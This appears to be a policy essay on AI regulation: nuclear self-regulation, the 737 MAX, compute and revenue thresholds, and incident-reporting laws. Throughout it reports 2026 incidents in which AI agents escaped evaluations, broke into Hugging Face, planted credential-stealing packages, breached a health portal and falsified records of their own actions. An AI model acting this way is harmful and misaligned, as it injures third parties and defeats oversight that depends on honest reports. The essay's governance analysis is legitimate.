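According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and around 91% by the time INPO's chief gave evidence to the US oil spill commission. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

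These before-and-after figures come from the head of the organisation that claims part of the credit. Researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did in the chemical industry, because INPO inspected every plant. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's lobby group, attributes later progress to several causes, including the utilities' safety culture, INPO and a strong public regulator.

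That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can fine a company and order a plant to close, whereas INPO has no legal authority. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and make sure the company had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in them. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They suggest that INPO may have succeeded because its members knew about this threat.

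The blogger Devanney argues instead that after Three Mile Island, nuclear companies realised that federal liability law made them one another's insurers, and that a plant that refused INPO's inspections would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's ratings do affect what plants pay for insurance. If he is right, shared liability explains much of the compliance with INPO that others credit to the regulator. But Congress had created that liability, so even on his account the companies were responding to law.

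AI resembles nuclear power in that a handful of companies share a reputation and know the technology better than any official, but it is a much harder case in other respects. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted something like INPO for oil drilling, but saw obstacles in the variety of the technology and companies' fear of losing trade secrets. Both obstacles apply to AI. Regulation also limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility that shut down a plant for repairs was less likely to lose customers to a rival.

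The most important difference may be that AI companies face no credible threat of government intervention. L.A. Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, recommends that AI companies build a similar body. It also concedes that companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. An AI version of INPO might therefore need legal backing to work like the original.

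### The Boeing 737 MAX: binding oversight that failed

A regulator with strong powers can still fail if it depends on the company for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf.

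The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 under this system. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing for withholding crucial information and the FAA for supervising the delegated work inadequately. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. Legal punishment came only after the crashes, when Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

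The disaster shows that approval before release doesn't guarantee safety when the people doing the checks answer to the company's managers. One case can't show how often delegation fails, though, and the FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became very safe. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to delegate. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them. The regulator's task would also be harder than the FAA's, because aircraft designs change slowly and engineers largely understand why planes fly, whereas AI developers can't fully explain their models' behaviour.

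### The case against binding rules

Critics of binding rules often object first that law changes too slowly to keep up with AI. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) compared regulators to Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can to stay in place. A statute that names today's dangerous capabilities or tests may be obsolete before its first court case. Companies' own rules also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's rewriting of its framework showed, but a company can revise them in weeks.

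Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the basic duty in the statute and the technical details in a code that officials update. Waiting until the technology settles has drawbacks too. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (L.A. Times, 2026) notes that doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not begin overseeing the coal dust that causes it until 1969.

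Leaving the details to a code makes regulatory capture a more serious objection, since the largest companies have the most experts to send to the drafting meetings. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* warns of capture by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets". Companies do try to influence which rules they face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Senate for licensing in May 2023. Nine days later, he warned that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law.

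Self-regulation, which City Journal prefers, gives the same companies even more influence. Ramos makes this criticism of proposals for an industry-run oversight body in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*. A public agency can at least show who influenced it. For example, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations a draft rule to comment on, it also put the draft in a public reading room.

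Loss of candour seems to me a more serious risk than either of these, and it is the harm a badly designed duty is most likely to cause.

INPO's officials told GAO that if INPO published its inspection reports, nuclear plants would become defensive, share less, and aim only for the legal minimum. AI developers could react similarly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against showing its transcripts to outside investigators if the contents could have led to fines.

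Secrecy also means the public may never learn of some safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The nuclear system limits this harm by letting companies discuss their weaknesses with INPO in confidence but requiring them to report significant events directly to the NRC, which makes those reports public. An AI law could do the same by protecting what developers tell a peer reviewer while punishing them for hiding an incident.

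The government's lack of skill is another problem. CAISI already tests frontier models, so City Journal goes too far in asserting that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, but unskilled inspection is dangerous. The L.A. Times article on nuclear power says that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than nothing, presumably because it reassures everyone. Even experienced inspectors miss things. The NRC inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 without detecting the potential for the extensive equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. In response, it began examining the hardware as well as the management. A government can hire better inspectors and learn from such failures, but only if it has the right to inspect.

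Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question more broadly where governments should direct their effort. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They call this resilience the most neglected defence. They also warn that protecting the status quo can block real benefits, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

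This is an argument against relying on developer rules alone, but it is compatible with having them. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer whichever company's model is involved in an attack. But it can prepare better if it learns early what new models can do, and developers usually know that first. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings, Wheeler (2026) emphasizes developers' own decisions, which he wants oriented toward the public interest. Resilience cannot achieve that, because it doesn't change how profitable it is for developers to shorten testing.

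## Deciding which models and developers are covered

In the game with two developers, a law that covered only A left A worse off than no law. A real law therefore needs to cover every developer whose models could do severe harm, and preferably few others, because each extra company takes up inspectors' time. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so legislators have mostly relied on stand-ins, such as the computing power used to train a model or its developer's revenue or spending.

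### Thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models based on their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. According to CSIS, providers of models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. From 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it against attack. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, can apply the same requirements to a model trained with less compute.

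California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and add a revenue test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the revenue test only determines which developers count as "large" and so have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A start-up with no income still has the lighter duties once it trains a model above the threshold.

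Congress is considering two bills that use money differently to decide what they cover. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, sorts developers into three tiers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system shut down after a serious incident.

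| Law or bill | Status | Who is covered | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Models from 10²³ FLOP | Models from 10²⁵ FLOP, or any that the AI Office designates |
| California S.B. 53 | Law | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
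| Illinois S.B. 315 | Law, effective January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in California | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Companies that offer others a system developed with over $100 million of computing, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | No separate tier |

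The Illinois dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the New York dates come from another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Calculating training compute

Compute has a practical advantage over every other test because the developer knows it in advance. The developer has to book chips before a training run starts, so it can work out whether the run will cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses this by covering a developer as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model.

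For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula includes only these active parameters.

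Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly ten times the European line and 4% short of the American one.

A regulator could check this figure against the hardware used. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 67 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for eight weeks. The regulator could then use invoices or data-centre logs to check whether the developer used roughly that much. This method makes it fairly easy to verify compute when a model is far above or below the threshold, but the useful speed of a chip varies too much to settle a dispute over a 4% difference.

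### How later training and use change the answer

The developer next puts the model through reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for this, and for any later fine-tuning, to that of the original run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported estimates that training after the first run took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. The example model's total would then be 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 10% and 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 20%, both above the American threshold.

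With less reinforcement learning, whether the model is covered can depend on what counts as training. Suppose the model generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then learns from them. The learning takes six operations per active parameter per token, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which brings the total to 9.96 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. Generating the attempts took another two operations per active parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. If those count as well, the total is 1.008 × 10²⁶ and the model is over the threshold.

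Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions about what counts toward the threshold. One is whether repeated work counts when a run crashes and the developer has to redo part of it. In the example, repeating 5% of the original run would be enough to cross the threshold. Others are whether to count an experimental technique that used a lot of computing and taught the model nothing, and whether all customer use becomes training if the model keeps learning during that use. Someone has to choose the answers, and two states with the same threshold could choose differently. Developers would then have a reason to arrange their runs to end just below the threshold.

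Distillation makes a much bigger difference. A large model generates training text for a smaller one, which can acquire much of the large model's ability. Training a small model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of this text takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. Counting the operations the large model used to generate the text raises the total for the same small model to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold. Also counting the large model's own training raises it to 1.06 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold.

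The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators later removed that clause. CSIS suggests that they saw its weakness, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful, and the clause would not have covered them.

Training compute doesn't include the computing a model does when it is used. The example model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it needs about a thousand times as many, and it may then solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is still 9.6 × 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many larger frontier models in maths and coding, though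 it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold for single models doesn't account for the combination.

### How many models are above each line

CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10²⁶. CSIS concluded from these figures that California's heavier duties would fall on only two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

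That count is probably too low. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that would meet a nearly identical test in a June federal draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and developers often don't publish the information needed to make one, so a public count can easily omit a model that its developer knows is over the threshold. The count also predates Gemini 4 and OpenAI's Astra.

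The number of models above a fixed threshold can only grow, because a model that crosses it stays above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any thresholds legislators set today. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will pass them too, and a regulator with a small staff could end up supervising dozens of developers whose models are no longer unusual.

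### Revenue and spending

Revenue is the easiest test to check, because companies already have to calculate it for tax. It also spares small firms the cost of compliance. But it is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded company can train frontier models for years before it sells anything. California's test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties only in 2028.

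New York's original law treated a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced that threshold with California's revenue figure. Companies now follow the same definition in both states, but a developer that spends a lot on computing and earns little no longer has the heavier duties in New York.

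Federal legislators have narrowed the exemption for AI developers with little revenue. The June draft required even an ordinary "frontier developer" to have $50 million in revenue, so a company without a product could have trained a model of any size without having any duties under it. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for the lowest tier. It still requires both revenue and spending for the upper two tiers, so a company that had spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework.

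Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal, which would cover developers of very large models if they have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Requiring only one of these seems better than requiring both, because a company that can spend a billion dollars a year on research can presumably afford to write down how it handles severe risks.

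Spending is harder to verify than revenue because the regulator needs the company's internal accounts, and someone has to decide how much of a salary or a data centre's cost belongs to AI development. The FRONTIER Act prevents some obvious ways of avoiding coverage. Spending counts whether the company books it as a running cost or as an investment, and the spending of affiliated companies is added together. The period covered is the previous 36 months, so a developer can't escape by moving a large bill into the next year.

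A test based on a developer's total spending can also cover a model that was cheap to train but relied on expensive earlier work. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, but the experiments that led to it seem to have cost far more. A bill in Michigan, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models within 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had R1 in mind.

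The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million of computing, at current prices for American cloud services. Suppose a dollar rents 10¹⁸ operations, so that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If the price halves, it becomes 2 × 10²⁶. The threshold therefore rises without any action by Congress, and ageing models don't accumulate above it. But if the Secretary of Homeland Security applies current prices to existing models, a model that needed $150 million of computing is no longer covered when the price halves, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

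The bill's revenue test poses a different problem because it counts only income from the covered system. OpenAI sells access to its models, so its figure would be fairly easy to find. Google would have to work out how much of its advertising income to attribute to a model that helps answer searches.

### Measured capability

A threshold based on what a model can do would come closest to what legislators care about. It would cover the distilled model in the example above, and a small model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for longer. Company frameworks already use such thresholds. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, for instance, apply regardless of training cost.

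A test based on a model's capabilities is also the most expensive to check, because experts have to examine each model. The result depends on how much computing power they give the model, which tools it has and whether it detects that it is being evaluated. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous behaviour may well first appear during training, when it is hardest to establish what a model can do. A law that applied only after a dangerous capability had been proven could therefore take effect too late.

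Their most important objection is that a threshold based on capabilities could discourage developers from investigating their own models. Suppose a developer suspects that its model could help someone design a pathogen. Under a compute threshold, it has the same duties whether or not it investigates. If the duties begin only when somebody finds the capability, the developer could stay outside the law by investigating carelessly. This matters because regulators rely heavily on developers to learn what new models can do.

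Measured capability therefore works better as an addition to a simpler test, with a public authority doing the measuring. The AI Office could use its power to designate smaller models in this way, but it would first have to learn that a small model deserves attention, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a July 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers themselves. Their sample rule would cover any entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration, and say that a law could equally count only spending on computing.

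They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous when its manufacturer reorganises, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A failure inside a bank can quickly make a sound financial product risky, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. They argue that a frontier developer is more like the bank. A spy could steal a new training method, an employee could sabotage the safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the committee meant to challenge them. A law that covers only models might not address any of these risks.

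Risks can also come from combining models. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each may look acceptable alone, and the weaker one may fall below every threshold, but the two together could be dangerous.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, because much of what went wrong was in how OpenAI monitored its tests and its staff responded to alarms. An inspector who looked only at one model's properties would have missed most of that.

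A company-based rule also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and give them new tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write criteria for when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability they have found in any of their systems, and report major decisions in between, regardless of what they call a modified system.

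The easiest problem to solve is a developer dividing its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the division would be conspicuous. A regulator would probably have more trouble checking what a company "plans" to spend. The sample definition of AI research refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute for years.

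A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If a start-up trains a small model on the answers of a larger competitor's model, a spending threshold misses both the start-up and its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but argue that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks, because the most advanced capabilities would appear there first. They add that society would also need to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure.

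A mixed design keeps most of the benefits. One large training run brings a developer under the law, and the duties then cover its security, staff and decisions as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this design. It identifies developers by compute, ranks them by revenue and spending, and requires the larger ones to have internal governance. But the safety framework it requires only has to cover the developer's frontier models, so a dangerous distilled model could be left out. Extending the framework to every model the company trains or uses would close this gap, though the company would need permission to deal briefly with harmless ones.

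### Unreleased models and the Kill Switch bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Rep. Lieu's office presents the bill alongside the incident in *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, but the bill might not apply to that incident, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

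The bill may not cover the break-in, for two reasons. It covers a company through a system that the company makes available to others, and at least one of the models in the break-in was an internal research model. It also counts an event as a "covered incident" only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. This exclusion could apply even if OpenAI already sold access to the other model.

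The bill is dated 13 July, before either company had made anything public, so its drafters probably didn't have this event in mind. They also had a good reason to exclude testing. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and if every success counted as an incident, developers would overwhelm the regulator with reports or test less. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, especially as the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an emergency is a bad time to argue over what it means. The drafters could avoid that dispute by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test.

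The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, and might be able to use those updates to cover unreleased models. The bill does not let the Secretary change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change the testing exclusion.

The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to cover the break-in. It applies to models that are "made available or used" in commerce, which should include a model that only the developer's staff can use. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control, and it excludes designed evaluations only for cases in which a model deceives its developer. One of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape when the bill came out and said that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Trahan's office. The bill still may not apply, because at least one of the models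 would have to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the bill doesn't define loss of control.

Some duties apply to a covered model only if its developer deploys it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a developer must publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. While the model stays inside the company, the developer has only the duties that don't depend on release, such as reporting incidents. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it too can cover a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

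### Recognising and replacing a stale threshold

A threshold is too high once models below it have the capabilities that worried legislators in the models above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan described this pattern in 2025, when OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in maths and coding within months. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Serious incidents involving models outside the law would be convincing evidence that the threshold is too high, but they would come late. A regulator could notice the problem earlier if several developers reported training compute just under the threshold, or if a growing share of their computing went into generating data and running models rather than training them.

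A long list of covered models that are ordinary by current standards and have caused no trouble is a sign that the threshold for coverage is too low. Inspectors are then spending time on those models that they could spend on frontier models.

Legislators have chosen different ways to correct these errors. California's law provides for regular recommendations on whether to change its definitions, and New York's lets officials make rules. The AI Office can designate a single model without changing the threshold for everyone else. California legislators considered a slower version of that power but abandoned it. The attorney general would have proposed a way to deal with risky smaller developers, but could not have covered them without a new law.

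The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but the official in charge can only raise them. This protects small developers from an agency that wants to regulate more companies. However, it conflicts with the bill's instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the official found that 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP had become enough to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the only remedy would be to ask Congress for a new law.

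It would be better to let the official move the compute threshold in either direction within limits that Congress sets, with published reasons and a right of appeal. A change under the FRONTIER Act would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. That is fair notice for a company that has to hire compliance staff, but a developer can train and release a new model in less time. The regulator would therefore also need something like the AI Office's power to designate a single model immediately.

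## Requiring disclosure and incident reports

A regulator can't deal with a dangerous model until it learns about it, usually from the developer. Disclosure laws require developers to provide this information but don't set a safety standard for their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's S.B. 53. Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. California therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check and later use to write better rules.

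### What a developer must do under S.B. 53

S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. Suppose model M's developer is large enough to have all the duties.

1. It publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, protection of the weights, internal governance and decisions about internal use. The developer reviews it every year and publishes any material change within 30 days.
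2. By the time it releases M, it publishes a report on the model. The report gives M's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and explains what part outsiders played in them.
3. Every quarter, it sends a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters.
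4. It reports any "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can report incidents too.
5. It does not retaliate against employees who disclose serious dangers. It tells them their rights and gives them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

Some of these duties require little of developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis that also covers California, points out that the quarterly summaries only have to include assessments the developer has chosen to make. A developer can therefore limit what Cal OES learns by studying its internal risks less thoroughly. An incident report only has to state when the incident happened, why the law covers it, and whether the model was in internal use, along with a short, plain description. Cal OES can't use S.B. 53 to demand a technical investigation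 or a second report.

### Deadlines in other laws

Legislators in New York and Illinois built on California's law. Both states also require large developers to keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The laws differ mainly in timing.

| Law | Duties apply from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
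| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | 72 hours or 15 days (summaries conflict) |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |

Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that it gave developers 72 hours to report incidents. Other summaries give the same time limits as California's law. The signed text determines which limits developers in Illinois must meet.

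The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that have signed the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

California may soon have a shorter deadline as well. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. An earlier report gives officials more time to react, but the developer will know less when writing it. After two days, a company may not know which of its models was involved. A 48-hour limit would therefore work best with a compulsory follow-up report, whereas S.B. 53 makes updates optional.

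### Events that count as incidents

A deadline makes no difference if the event isn't reportable. S.B. 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage;
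- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet any of the first three conditions. Nobody stole a frontier model's weights, no one was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which could fit the fourth condition, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to judge that itself. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state held that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

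LawAI adds that a developer might not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model weights either, because the theft alone injures nobody. New York and Illinois also generally require reports only when there is actual harm. The June draft of the federal bill did not require harm, but it left out deception by the model.

The European definition has a different defect. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose, before they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI explains that "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data might not count.

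The European Commission has tried to solve this problem with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. Neither binds the courts, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it could have argued that it had no duty to do so if it had tested only the internal model that was mainly responsible. The AI Act applies most clearly to models on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release that model. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for the report, which then had to cover the internal model too.

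LawAI proposes that California define incidents by observable events. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. This duty would cover all of the developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold and those still in training.

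An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May 2026. Under LawAI's definition, OpenAI would have had to report this by about 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. A 48-hour rule would have moved the deadline to 28 May. Cal OES could not have stopped the tests, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the escape to a public authority. That might have alerted the company's leaders, who in July still didn't see the significance of the agents' message board.

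Developers can only report incidents they know about. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered the takeover before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

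In August, OpenAI called for California's S.B. 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Requiring both conditions is too narrow, because agents that take over a public wiki, for example, may not compromise anything confidential.

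### What governments learned, and how

Authorities learned of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 by very different routes.

| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did | What authorities were told |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a public library of software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office |
| Australian health portal, June | Breached a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | Australia's government heard in September; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
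| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the company's production systems | OpenAI told the public on 21 July and also reported it to the AI Office |
| German wiki | Took over the site | OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office |

LawAI and The Next Web are the sources for the European reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date on which Australia heard. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

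OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack within about a day of suspecting its own models, well within the 15 days that a legal limit would have allowed. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The Australian government waited about three months after the breach to be told. A legal deadline would have shortened that wait only if OpenAI had discovered the breach well before September, because the deadline runs from discovery.

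S.B. 53 would not have helped Australia much even with a broader definition of an incident. The developer reports to Cal OES, which may pass the report to the US government. The US government may then inform another country. A duty to notify the victim directly would be simpler and faster.

Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. His complaint was reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It doesn't necessarily conflict with LawAI's account, since OpenAI may have filed its report after publishing the post. The Commission also could not enforce the rules against developers until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

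### The counts of 80 and 27

California's investigation of OpenAI offers the best comparison of voluntary and compelled disclosure. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents than OpenAI acknowledged to investigators.

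If these figures are right, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of, which was less than it had promised. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

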